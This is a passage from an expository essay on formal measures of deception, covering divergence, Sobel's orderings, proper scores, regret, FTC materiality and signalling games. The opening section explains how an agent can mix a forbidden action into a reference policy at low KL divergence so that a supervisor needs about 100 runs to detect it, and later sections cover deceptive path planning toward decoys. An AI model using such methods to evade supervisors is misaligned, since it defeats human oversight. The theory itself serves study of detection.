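In their simplest example, the reference policy takes the agent to a certain forbidden state one time in ten, and the agent wants to get there at least one time in five. If the agent always chooses an action that leads straight there, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If it chooses that action only 11% of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy, it reaches the state about 20% of the time, and the divergence is

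0.2 ln (0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln (0.8/0.9) = 0.04.

This number is the expected weight of evidence, per run, for the agent's actual policy over the reference policy. A supervisor who suspected exactly this deviation would need about 100 runs to collect evidence of 85 to 1 against the agent on average. The agent that always takes the direct route produces evidence of 10 to 1 in a single run. An infinite divergence means that the agent might do something the reference policy never does, and one such act would reveal the deviation. Karabag and colleagues also find that a deceptive agent is easier to detect when the reference policy is more restrictive, since odd behaviour has more innocent explanations under a looser policy.

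*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) justifies the same measure with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which implies that the rates of false alarms and missed deceptions for any test the supervisor uses add up to at least ½e^(−D), where D is the divergence. For the agent that mixes its actions, the sum is at least 0.48, compared with 1 for a supervisor who flips a coin.

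Low divergence of this kind is little evidence that anyone's beliefs are true. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of three cups. An honest performer always points at the ball, and a dishonest one always points at the next cup along. Both point at each cup a third of the time, so the divergence between their gestures alone is zero, but an observer who trusts the dishonest performer is certain of the wrong cup every time. Conversely, if the honest performer unexpectedly names the cup instead of pointing, the divergence from the expected behaviour is infinite, but the observer still learns where the ball is.

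Divergences between behaviours are related to an observer's belief when each hypothesis about the agent predicts different behaviour. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) considers a team that must spread its members over several target locations while an adversary tries to guess the intended allocation. The paper models the behaviour that the adversary would expect for each possible allocation. To exaggerate toward a decoy, the team maximises its divergence from the behaviour expected for the true allocation minus its divergence from the behaviour expected for the decoy. This difference is the expected log-likelihood ratio in favour of the decoy, so it is also the amount by which a Bayesian adversary's log-odds are expected to shift from the true allocation toward the decoy. Because these divergences can be infinite, Chen and colleagues add a small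 constant to the probabilities. The team can instead create ambiguity by minimising its largest divergence from any of the expected behaviours.

In a study with 320 participants, exaggeration and ambiguity both made people worse at identifying the team's targets until late in the route, and exaggeration worked better. Participants also favoured targets close to the starting point, even when Chen and colleagues mirrored the map to rule out a preference for one side of the screen. The model of the adversary did not include this preference for nearby targets.

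A planner can also score the observer's belief about its goal directly. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, describe a cost for exaggeration equal to 1 plus the probability of the true goal minus the probability of the most likely decoy. Lower costs mean more deception. If the cups were goals and cup 2 the true one, the cost would be 2 for the whole truth, 1 for silence and 4/9 for the misleading gesture. Unlike the divergence from a truthful-policy posterior, this cost depends explicitly on which goal is true, so certainty of the truth always counts as the least deceptive outcome. It can still be misleading for smaller changes in belief. If belief goes from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.55, 0.3, 0.15), the true goal gains probability, but the leading decoy gains more, so the cost falls from 0.8 to 0.75.

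## Which decisions each measure protects

None of the four measures depends on what the observer will do with the belief, so each gives the same value whether the change in belief loses or gains the observer money. Suppose the ball is under cup 2 and the observer wins a prize for guessing correctly. If the prize is £2 for cup 2 and £1 for either of the others, an observer who sees no gesture chooses cup 2 and wins £2. After the misleading gesture, they choose cup 1 and win nothing. If the prizes are instead £1, £4 and £5 for cups 1, 2 and 3, an observer who sees no gesture chooses cup 3 and wins nothing. After the same gesture, they expect £0.78 from cup 1 and £0.89 from cup 2, so they choose cup 2 and win £4.

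### Deception that harms everyone in a class

Sobel deals with this by fixing a class of preferences. One belief is more damaging than another, relative to that class, if acting on it leaves no observer with preferences in the class better off than acting on the other would, and leaves at least one such observer worse off. The comparison uses what observers get in the true state, which may differ from what they expect. Sobel then looks for an ordering of beliefs, defined without mentioning preferences, that ranks the same pairs the same way.

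Sobel's 2020 paper does this for the strong and proportional orderings. Sobel's lecture *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (2023) adds the constrained and KL orderings, among others. In the table, b and b′ are two beliefs the observer might hold.

| Ordering | b′ is more deceptive than b if | Matching preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | b is a mixture of b′ and certainty of the truth | All preferences |
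| Constrained | The truth has less probability under b′, and no false state has less | Bets on single states, with the option of not betting |
| Proportional | Under b′ the truth loses ground to some false state and gains on none | One correct action for each state |
| KL | The truth has less probability under b′ | Bets spread over the states, with winnings valued logarithmically |

Each ordering implies the ones below it. A stricter ordering corresponds to a larger class of preferences, because more kinds of observer have to agree that b′ is no improvement.

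The result for the strong ordering follows from a short calculation. Let b = k b′ + (1 − k) × (certainty of the truth), with k less than 1. Let y and y′ be the observer's best actions under b and b′, U(s*, y) the value of y in the true state, and E′ an expectation under b′. Since y is best under b,

k E′[U(y)] + (1 − k) U(s*, y) ≥ k E′[U(y′)] + (1 − k) U(s*, y′).

But y′ is best under b′, so E′[U(y′)] is at least E′[U(y)]. The inequality can hold only if U(s*, y) is at least U(s*, y′). Mixing some of the truth into a belief therefore never makes the resulting action worse. Sobel also shows that if b is not such a mixture, there is a decision where b′ leads the observer to a better action.

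The KL ordering tests whether log loss has risen. An observer who spreads a stake over the cups and values winnings logarithmically does best by staking in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Suppose the stake is £9 and the winning cup returns three times what the observer put on it. With the even prior they get £9 back, and after the misleading gesture they get £6. The logarithm of their winnings falls by 0.405, which equals the rise in log loss.

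Four comparisons distinguish the orderings, again with the ball under cup 2. The "opposite gesture" points the observer toward cup 2 as strongly as the misleading gesture points toward cup 1, and produces the belief (2/9, 7/9, 0).

| Is this belief more deceptive | than this one? | Strong | Constrained | Proportional | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading gesture (7/9, 2/9, 0) | Silence (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | No | No | No | Yes |
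| Silence (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | "Not cup 3" (1/2, 1/2, 0) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) | Silence (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading gesture (7/9, 2/9, 0) | Opposite gesture (2/9, 7/9, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The misleading gesture makes the truth more likely relative to cup 3. This keeps the gesture from being proportionally deceptive compared with silence, and it is also why the gesture could help the observer whose largest prize was on that cup. No choice of prizes can make the misleading gesture better for the observer than the opposite one. The belief (2/9, 7/9, 0) is 2/7 of (7/9, 2/9, 0) plus 5/7 of certainty that the ball is under cup 2, so the comparison meets even the strong test. The same is true if the baseline is the performer saying "not cup 3". How harmful the gesture is therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the observer's preferences.

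The second row shows the effect of letting the observer decline to bet. Suppose a £1 stake returns £2.50 for a correct bet on cup 1 and £1.50 for a correct bet on either of the others, and the observer can keep the £1 instead. After hearing "not cup 3", they expect a bet on cup 1 to return £1.25 on average, so they bet and lose. If they are told nothing, they expect only £0.83, so they keep their money. The hint was true and raised the truth's probability, but it cost them £1.

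Sobel sees drawbacks in both published orderings. With three or more states, one belief is rarely an exact mixture of another belief and the truth, so few messages are strongly deceptive. The proportional ordering covers a much wider range of beliefs, and Sobel suggests it may count too many messages as deceptive unless we know the observer's preferences are of the matching kind.

### When the decision is known

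If we know what the observer is deciding, we can tailor the ordering to that decision. In the simplest version of the cups game, the prize is the same for every cup, so the observer chooses the most likely one. In his lecture, Sobel calls one belief "zenith deceptive" compared with a second if the truth is among the most likely states under the second but not under the first. The move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0) meets this condition, although log loss does not change. A message that lowers the probability of the truth from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves two rivals at 0.25 each is not zenith deceptive, because the observer still chooses correctly.

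Many decisions are whether to accept or reject a proposal. Suppose the observer gains W by accepting in some states, loses L by accepting in the rest, and gets nothing by rejecting. They accept if the probability of the favourable states is above L/(W + L). A message is deceptive if it lowers this probability when the true state is favourable, or raises it when the true state is unfavourable. This is the false mass measure with only one proposition on its list, that the state is favourable.

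Honest information can count as deceptive when the list is this narrow. Suppose someone offers the observer a bet that wins £2 if the ball is under cup 2 or cup 3 and loses £3 if it is under cup 1. The observer needs a probability of winning above 0.6 to accept. They start at 2/3, but the hint "not cup 3" lowers this to 1/2, so they decline a bet that would have won. The same hint made their belief about the ball's location more accurate, raising their probability for cup 2, where the ball is, from 1/3 to 1/2.

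A third kind of decision is how much of something to buy. The states are ordered, for example by product quality, and the buyer wants more when quality is higher. When the true quality is the lowest possible, one belief is more deceptive than another if it shifts probability toward higher qualities, so greater exaggeration counts as worse.

Sobel's examples from US consumer protection fit these types. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with devices that cheated emissions tests, which affected whether people bought them. The company Machinima paid people to include Xbox footage in their video reviews and asked them to keep the payments secret, which could affect viewers' choice of console. Advertisements for POM Wonderful pomegranate juice claimed health benefits on inadequate evidence, and the likely harm was that people bought too much of it. The lecture recommends the strong ordering as the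 conservative choice when one knows nothing about the listener's aims.

### Scores as averages over decisions

Sobel's orderings leave many pairs of beliefs unranked. A numerical score ranks every pair, but only by letting gains in some decisions offset losses in others. In 1989 the statistician M. J. Schervish proved a theorem that makes this trade-off explicit. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains the theorem with a decision about an umbrella.

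Alice loses 1 if she carries an umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if the rain catches her without it, and nothing if she leaves it at home on a dry day. She should carry it if her probability of rain is above 2/5. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so her avoidable losses are 3 for leaving the umbrella at home in the rain and 2 for carrying it on a dry day. Dividing both by their sum gives 3/5 and 2/5. Any choice between two options can be put in this form. If c is the probability above which someone should act, the avoidable loss is 1 − c for wrongly holding back and c for wrongly acting, both multiplied by the stakes (here 5).

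People usually form beliefs before they know which decisions they will face. Let w(c) be the importance of decisions with cutoff c, that is, how likely they are to arise multiplied by their expected stakes. Someone who gives a proposition probability x then expects to lose

∫ₓ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if it is true, and

∫₀ˣ c w(c) dc if it is false.

By Schervish's theorem, these two formulas always give a proper score, and a strictly proper one if w is positive almost everywhere. With a few uninteresting exceptions, every proper score for a single proposition has this form. Equal weight on every cutoff gives the Brier score. The weight 1/[c(1 − c)], which is greatest near 0 and 1, gives log loss, and the spherical rule puts most weight near 1/2. Levinstein thinks the spherical rule suits beliefs about rain, since few everyday plans depend on whether its probability is above or below 5%. For a house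 fire, the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a good deal to someone buying insurance, so log loss is a better fit. It is still imperfect, because nobody's choices depend on whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten million.

The theorem also shows that if a misleading message lowers the observer's probability for a true proposition from x to x′, it changes only the decisions with cutoffs between x′ and x. The first formula gives each measure's implied weight and its penalty for each changed decision.

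| Measure, for one true proposition | Weight w(c) | Penalty (1 − c) w(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 1/(1 − c) | 1 |
| Rise in squared error (Brier) | 2 | 2(1 − c) |
| Rise in log loss | 1/[c(1 − c)] | 1/c |
| Log-odds shift against the truth | 1/[c(1 − c)²] | 1/[c(1 − c)] |

The plain fall in probability penalises every changed decision equally. Log loss gives the largest penalties at low cutoffs, where even a slight chance that something is true is reason to act, as when an alarm might mean a fire. The log-odds shift also gives large penalties at high cutoffs, where acting requires near certainty. The 6.9-nat shift from the honest caveat about a phone number reflects decisions in which wrongly acting is between about a thousand and a million times as bad as wrongly holding back, which isn't the case when the only risk is dialling a stranger.

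This also explains why false mass rewards overstatement. It penalises a truth by its missing probability, which requires the weight 1/(1 − c), and a falsehood by its probability, which requires 1/c. No single set of expected decisions gives both weights, so the score is not proper.

Levinstein extends the theorem to a whole belief by adding up scores for separate propositions, each with its own weights. A proposition about rain usually gets more weight than one about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. Each action counts as a bet on the set of states in which it beats the alternatives. Choosing the list of propositions for false mass, or the weights in Dunn's scores, therefore means choosing whose decisions count and how much. In the cups example, ordinary log loss scores only the proposition "the ball is under cup 2". Moving to (2/3, 1/3, 0) changes no bet on that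 proposition, although it changes many bets on the other cups.

Divergence from the truthful-policy posterior gives decisions the same weights as log loss does, but it can penalise a message for decisions that would have gone badly only in a state other than the actual one.

### Regret

One can also measure the loss in the actual decision directly. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define the regret of a conversation as

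(listener's expected reward from acting on the prior) − (listener's expected reward from acting on the updated belief),

summed over the steps of the interaction. A speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. (The printed formula has the two terms the other way round, but this is the version their text describes.) In other words, a speaker deceives if the listener would have done better never to have spoken to them.

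If an observer wins £9 for choosing the right cup and picks at random between equally likely cups, they win £3 on average when they hear nothing. The misleading gesture reduces this to zero, a regret of £3. "Not cup 3" raises it to £4.50, a regret of −£1.50, and the whole truth raises it to £9, a regret of −£6. The partial hint is altruistic on this definition, but damaging on Sobel's if the performer could have named the cup.

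The definition does not specify the reward, which can be success at the listener's task, the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, or a combination. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to the truth, the regret of a single message is the rise in the listener's log loss. Abdulhai and colleagues use "deceptive regret" for a different quantity in a later dialogue experiment.

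Alon and colleagues compare the victim with a better reasoner instead of with someone who heard nothing. They compare the reward the victim can expect from choosing on false beliefs with the reward of an agent who models the deceiver deeply enough to see through the bluff. This baseline suits a victim who could have detected the trick from the available evidence. It is less useful when the deceiver has hidden the evidence, since deeper reasoning would not recover it.

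The forum post *Formalizing Deception* proposes calling an observation deceptive exactly when it makes the wrong decision more likely. Accurate evidence therefore counts as deceptive if someone responds by doing the opposite of what it supports. According to the post, the definition does have odd results like this, but probably mostly in toy examples where the decision-maker's policy makes little sense. The definition works better for competent poker players, whose decisions usually improve with their information.

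### Material impact

US law takes an intermediate position. FTC (1983), the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception, treats a misleading practice as deceptive only if it is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The Commission presumes this of explicit claims and of claims about health, safety and other matters that would concern a reasonable consumer. In other cases it may ask for evidence, such as a reliable survey or higher prices for products with the advertised feature.

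The statement treats materiality and injury as two names for one concept, because it counts a consumer who would otherwise have chosen differently as injured. A changed choice is a weaker condition than Sobel's damage or positive regret. Suppose a false claim about a motor persuades a shopper to buy a vacuum cleaner that suits them better than the one they would otherwise have bought. The claim changed their choice, so it was material, but their regret is negative. Checking for a changed choice is much easier than working out which product would have served each shopper best. This test also prevents sellers from defending a lie by arguing that it helped customers.

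The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal published in July, would apply the law on deceptive practices to companies that market AI systems. Its test is whether a material practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as the law firm Reed Smith also explains in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

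### Deception that does no harm

Many people would say that a kind lie is still deception. Suppose a colleague always arrives ten minutes late, so a friend says that a 3:00 meeting is at 2:50, and the colleague arrives on time. If the reward is punctuality, the friend was altruistic, but the lie still made the colleague sure of something false. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) notes that researchers, particularly in social robotics, increasingly regard deception as something that often benefits the deceived as well as the deceiver, which would make no sense if deception were harmful by definition.

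Sobel agrees that it should not be, and mentions a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis and a speaker who deceives someone to stop them from harming themselves. These cases are consistent with the result that a strongly deceptive message never helps anyone, because that result assumes that listeners choose the best action for their beliefs and care only about outcomes. The late colleague violates the first assumption, and the doctor's patient violates the second because the knowledge itself is painful. Levinstein also sets aside the value of beliefs in themselves, such as the pleasure of thinking that your colleagues like you.

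So the objection succeeds against any definition that looks only at how a particular listener's task turned out. It has much less force against Sobel's orderings, which use harm to a whole class of possible listeners to decide what counts as further from the truth. The lie about the meeting helped the colleague who heard it, but it still counts as deceptive because a punctual colleague with the same false belief would have wasted ten minutes.

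Abdulhai and colleagues also found that, in each of their three settings, people's ratings of deceptiveness correlated more strongly with regret about beliefs than with regret about the task. For conversations about a house sale, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.34. Combining the two measures raised the correlation slightly, to 0.70, so harm may also affect how deceptive an act seems.

The materiality requirement is still reasonable, because the Commission is deciding which practices to prohibit and has good reason to ignore false impressions that change nobody's choices. A planner can likewise use damage to decide which of its misleading messages matter most, but it must model both what the listener wants and what they believe. An error in either model can make a harmful message look harmless.

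Abdulhai and colleagues do not resolve the case where a listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but improve on the features that matter for the task. Schervish's theorem gives a way to approach it. If the listener will only ever face that task, the message counts as an improvement under a score weighted toward the task's cutoffs. If the listener may later use the same beliefs for other decisions, the score must also include those decisions, and the message may then count as misleading.

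## Observers who expect to be misled

An observer who knows how often a performer plays tricks can allow for them. A single gesture may still leave this observer further from the truth. But the observer's log loss never rises on average across the gestures the performer might make with the ball in the same place, weighted by how often the performer makes each one. A performer can therefore mislead an observer on average only if the observer is wrong about the performer's policy.

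### The average gain

Let s* be the true state, and suppose the observer knows the agent's policy π. Recall that a message m changes the log probability of the true state by ln [π(m | s*) / P(m)]. Averaging over the messages that the agent sends in s* gives

Σ π(m | s*) ln [π(m | s*) / P(m)] = D(π(· | s*) ‖ P).

This is the KL divergence between how often the agent sends each message in the true state and how often the observer expects each message overall. It cannot be negative, because ln x is never more than x − 1. Applying this to the ratio P(m)/π(m | s*) gives

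−D ≤ Σ π(m | s*) [P(m)/π(m | s*) − 1] = Σ P(m) − Σ π(m | s*) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the messages that the agent sometimes sends in s*. The average gain is zero only if the agent sends every message exactly as often in the true state as the observer expects overall.

Francetich and Kreps (2014) state the result in this logarithmic form in *Bayesian inference does not lead you astray…on average*. In a working-paper version, they state it for the probability itself, whose average after the message is never below the prior. The result holds even if the observer's prior is badly wrong, as long as it gives the true state some probability.

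The misleading gesture comes from a policy under which the performer usually gestures toward cup 2 when the ball is there, but sometimes gestures toward cup 1.

| Gesture toward | How often | Posterior for cup 2 | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 2 | 7/9 | 7/9 | +0.847 |
| Cup 1 | 2/9 | 2/9 | −0.405 |
| Average | | 0.654 | +0.569 |

The observer knows about the trick, but their belief still moves toward falsehood two times in nine. Fallis and Lewis think a theory of deception should allow for this, since poker players can fall for a bluff even when they know their opponent bluffs.

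Large losses are rare, however. Suppose a message cuts the observer's probability for the true state to a tenth of its prior value or less. The agent then sends that message in that state at most a tenth as often as the observer expected to receive it. In that state, the total probability of all such messages is therefore at most 1/10.

The guarantee covers log loss, the probability of the true state, and the log-odds against any one fixed rival, but not the Brier score. Suppose a witness always says truthfully whether Harry has an alibi. If Tom is the culprit, the detective hears of the alibi every time, and the Brier score always gets worse. The guarantee can also fail for false mass over a list of overlapping propositions. Even if the seller always says truthfully whether there is a garage, and the buyer knows this, the false mass still rises when the seller mentions the garage.

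The choice of the prior as the baseline also matters. When the ball is under cup 2, the observer's average log loss is 0.530 under the mixed policy, 0.693 after the honest hint "not cup 3", and zero after being told the cup. The mixed policy is therefore better on average than the honest hint but worse than the whole truth.

A gain in accuracy also doesn't guarantee a gain in payoff. In the mating game from which Fallis and Lewis take these numbers, females are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. A male gets a payoff of 10 if he takes a terrestrial female to dry land or an amphibious one to the water, and 8 if he takes either to the beach, which both prefer. Purely aquatic females can mate only in the water. If he is 7/9 sure of a female's type, acting on his best guess yields only 7.8 on average, so he chooses the beach. He would have chosen the water if he had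 heard nothing. The signals of amphibious females therefore always lower his payoff by 2, although they improve his log loss by 0.569 on average. He accepts this because knowing the signals raises his average payoff over all three types from 6.7 to 8.7.

### Fireflies that have learned about mimics

The predatory *Photuris* female, who copies another firefly's mating flash, presents the same problem in nature. Zack Davis gives a fictional numerical example in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* A firefly entering a new area assigns a probability of 1/3 to a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing of interest. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes the firefly certain of a mate. When the first predator copies the flash, the firefly's probability for the true state, a predator, falls from 1/6 to 0. Once the prey have adapted to predators that always copy the flash, seeing one moves their belief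 to 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. A predator's flash then doubles the probability of the true state, so log loss falls by 0.693 nats.

Suppose the firefly thinks that a predator flashes with probability x, while mates always do. After a flash, it gives a predator a probability of x/(2 + x), which is more than 1/6 if x is more than 2/5. The log-loss score therefore changes sign at x = 2/5, and above that value the predator's flash no longer counts as misleading. The log-odds shift from predator to mate is ln(1/x), which is positive when x is below 1 and zero when the firefly expects every predator to copy a mate's flash.

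Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that mimicry at equilibrium is sneaky but not deceptive. They later changed their minds, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) gives a new account of what signals mean. On this account, mimicry misleads and deceives the receiver, even though he correctly learns that he is dealing with either a mate or a mimic.

Davis favours an idea from Skyrms and the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett, who take a signal's meaning from the part of the game where sender and receiver share an interest. Mates and males both want the flash to show where mates are, so it means "a mate is here" and is false when a predator sends it. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, instead use biological function. They call a trait deceptive if its function is to produce in the receiver the same representation as the thing it partly copies, but with false content.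 This definition covers stick insects, which send no signal. Under either approach, the verdict stays the same when the prey adapt. But neither measures how far anyone's belief has moved, so they supplement the four measures rather than repair them.

A simpler repair is to measure only the firefly's belief about whether a mate is present. The true answer is no, and the probability the firefly assigns to that answer falls from 2/3 to 1/3 even at equilibrium. Log loss on this question rises by 0.693 nats, exactly as much as it falls when the three states are treated separately. The flash informs the firefly about predators but misleads it about mates, and the firefly approaches because it hopes to find a mate.

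The same choice arises with human liars. A commenter on Davis's post imagines a population in which 49% are good and truthful, 49% are evil and truthful, and 2% are evil liars. You ask a stranger, who is an evil liar, "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes. Your probability for "evil liar" rises from 2% to 3.9%, so the lie lowers your log loss over the three types. But your probability for "evil" falls from 51% to 3.9%, which raises your log loss on whether the stranger is good or evil by 2.57 nats.

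The average-gain result still holds for the question of good or evil. Averaged over all evil people, the answers improve log loss by 0.55 nats, because most evil people admit they are evil, and this outweighs the effect of the liars, who mislead every time. The result applies to the policy the observer knows, which here is the policy of the whole population. It therefore doesn't rule out that an individual misleads the observer, if the observer can't tell that individual apart from more honest people.

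Sometimes a different measure shows the problem without any such regrouping. Another commenter describes a search for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses help and one third send searchers the opposite way. If the object is north, a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so log loss improves, but the probability for south rises to 2/3 and the searcher walks directly away from the object. The Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89, and the log-odds of south against north rise by 0.693 nats.

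### Judging the signalling system

Some philosophers would judge a signal by its role in the system. Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that help keep the receiver responding to it from uses that would undermine the response if they became more common. He calls the second kind non-maintaining and counts it as deceptive. This definition fits the fireflies well, because the prey would do better to ignore the flashes if enough of them came from predators.

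Fallis and Lewis make the idea precise by asking what would happen if the sender sent a signal more often in a given state. The use is non-maintaining if the receiver would then do better by responding differently. In the mating game, an amphibious female who signals "terrestrial" misleads the male. Even if amphibious females always did so, he would still do best on the beach, so the use is maintaining. An amphibious female who signals "amphibious" informs him. But if amphibious females sent that signal more than 8/9 of the time, he would become confident enough to take them to the water, so this honest use is non-maintaining. The test depends on the receiver's actions, which can stay the same while the receiver's belief gets worse.

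This precise version is also hard to apply to the fireflies. If every predator already flashes, none can flash more often to undermine the response. To get Godfrey-Smith's answer, one has to imagine more predators instead.

Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to judging single signals at all. He treats sender and receiver as joint managers of a channel that turns states into actions, and looks for channels that serve both. In the mating game, one efficient compromise gives females an average payoff of 7.33 and males 9.33, each halfway between the best and worst they can get from an efficient arrangement. Under this compromise, terrestrial females send the "beach" signal 70% of the time and amphibious females 30%. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's belief moves to (0.7, 0.3, 0). Log loss rises by 0.105 and the Brier score by 0.313, so the signal misleads on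 either measure. Martínez doesn't dispute the label "deceptive", but he thinks it odd to call a signal manipulative when it belongs to an arrangement designed to be fair. He adds that a receiver can also manipulate, by withholding actions the sender wants.

The average-gain result removes some of the tension. Amphibious females in this arrangement send a different signal the other 70% of the time, and their signals improve the male's log loss by 0.116 nats on average. A fair policy can therefore inform the receiver on average in every state and still include messages that mislead. Martínez also points out that any channel can work with a sender who reveals everything and a receiver who picks actions at random in the right proportions, which would give the same payoffs without any misleading signals. But a male who knew that a female was terrestrial would then have to accept a payoff of 8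 on the beach when he could have 10 on land, and the misleading signal means the females don't have to rely on his restraint.

In *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, Davis accepts that a codeword in a shared code need not be a lie, but he still wants to distinguish signals designed to reflect the facts relevant to a decision from signals designed to control someone else's decision. His example is a health agency that advises against masks during a shortage so that doctors can have them. The advice may be an excellent way to manage a channel from states to actions, but it misleads people about how to avoid disease, and a measure of belief should register that however good the reasons for the advice are.

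### Credulous, rational and mistaken observers

Everything so far has assumed that the observer knows the policy. If the observer believes the policy is π̂ when it is really π, and therefore expects message m with overall probability P̂(m), the average gain in the true state becomes

D(π(· | s*) ‖ P̂) − D(π(· | s*) ‖ π̂(· | s*)).

The first term is the gain from messages that stand out from what the observer expects overall. The second is the loss from being wrong about what the agent does in this state. This loss is zero for a rational observer. An agent misleads on average when the loss is larger than the gain.

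Suppose a performer always names one of the two empty cups, chosen at random. The ball is under cup 2, and the observer starts with an even prior over the three cups. A nearly credulous observer expects the performer to name the right cup nine times in ten and each of the others one time in twenty. The formula gives ln (3/2) − ln 10, a loss of 1.897 nats. For an observer who knew the policy, the second term would be zero, and the observer would gain 0.405 nats by ruling out the named cup.

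An observer can also go wrong by trusting an honest source too much. Suppose a performer gestures toward one of two cups and is right 70% of the time. An observer who knows this gains 0.082 nats on average. One who thinks the performer is right 60% of the time still gains 0.061, but one who thinks 90% loses 0.071, and one who thinks 99% loses 0.695. Observers lose on average if they put the figure above about 86%.

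In *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, Braghieri (2023) finds the same asymmetry in decisions. He calls an observer with mistaken beliefs about signals a biased decoder, such as a driver who wrongly thinks she knows German and enters a car park through the gate marked "Ausfahrt" (exit). He proves that, with two states and two signals, a biased decoder never loses by using the signals in any decision if and only if each posterior lies between the true prior and the correct posterior. If the observer overreacts, there is always some decision in which ignoring the signals would have been better. For example, the observer who thinks the gestures are 90% reliable would take a bet that wins £1 if the gesture is right and loses £4 if it is wrong. This observer expects to make an average of 50p but in fact loses an average of 50p.

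Braghieri treats deceived receivers as biased decoders, so he is less ready than Fallis and Lewis to call a bluff deceptive when the receiver knows exactly how often the bluffer bluffs. This is partly because Braghieri values the signals as a whole, while Fallis and Lewis score one signal in one state.

It is often reasonable to start by assuming that people are credulous. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* notes that humans are generally poor at detecting deception and that, according to Truth-Default Theory, they assume others are telling the truth. But some people do become suspicious, and their suspicion can reverse a score.

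### One level deeper

If the ball is under cup 2 and the performer says "It's under cup 1", the nearly credulous observer mostly believes the message. An observer who reasons one level deeper thinks the performer is trying to fool someone credulous, and so expects the performer to name the right cup only 10% of the time and each empty cup 45% of the time.

| | Nearly credulous | One level deeper |
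|---|---|---|
| Belief after "cup 1" | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) |
| Change in the truth's probability | −0.283 | +0.117 |
| Change in false mass (exclusive states) | +0.283 | −0.117 |
| Rise in log loss | 1.897 | −0.300 |
| Log-odds shift from cup 2 to cup 1 | 2.890 | −1.504 |
| D(t‖q), if the truthful policy is to name the cup | 2.457 | 0.526 |

The lie misleads the credulous observer and informs the suspicious one. The suspicious observer would also have distrusted the truthful statement, "cup 2", so the lie leaves them better off than the truth would have. An observer who expects the performer to tell the truth as a double bluff is misled by the lie, as the credulous observer is. The divergence is the only measure that does not reverse between the credulous and suspicious observers, because it has no sign.

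*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates this kind of escalation with interactive POMDPs. A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, guesses which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two walking distances and the two prices.

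Suppose the apple is one step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is nine steps away and worth 9.5. A naive buyer walks to the orange, and a trusting seller infers that it is worth at least 9. A buyer who can simulate the seller's inference takes the apple instead, which gives up 1 unit of immediate payoff but keeps the price of the orange down. A seller who reasons one level deeper expects this trick and ignores the choice of a nearby apple, but takes a walk to a distant apple as strong evidence of a real preference. A buyer who can simulate this seller's inference has little opportunity to deceive.

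Alon and colleagues track the game with three quantities that fit the formulas above. The first is the mutual information between the buyer's preferences and first choice, which is the average gain D(π(· | s) ‖ P), averaged again over the possible preferences. It is zero when a buyer takes the nearby apple whatever they prefer. Such a policy hides the preference, and a buyer can do no better on average against a seller who knows the policy. The second is the divergence between the buyer's actual policy and the one the seller assumes, which is the cost term for a mistaken observer. Alon and colleagues use it to measure how well the deception works, but determining whether the seller ends up further from the truth also requires the gain term. The third is their measure of scepticism, the divergence of the seller's posterior from the prior, which measures how far a belief moves but not in which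 direction.

Deeper reasoning doesn't always protect the observer. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated twelve rounds of a game in which a sender offers part of a sum of money and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Simple senders start by offering nothing and raise the offer when the receiver refuses. Other senders make random offers, regardless of refusals.

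A receiver who knows about these two types can usually tell them apart from the first offer, and refuses simple senders' offers to make them offer more. A strategic sender exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which looks random, and then offering the minimum. The receiver stops refusing. A receiver who reasons one level deeper recognizes the deception and retaliates by pretending to be harder to please than they are.

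But that deeper receiver does badly against senders who have no strategy. It takes an average of five rounds to recognise a random sender, compared with two for the shallower receiver. It also mistakes simple senders for random ones, because their low offers don't look strategic. It then accepts those offers, so it never discovers that refusing would have improved them. The simple senders mislead it even though they have no model of its beliefs. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon and colleagues explore an alternative to deeper reasoning, in which the observer watches for behaviour that doesn't fit its model of the other agent.

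### When the planner has the wrong observer

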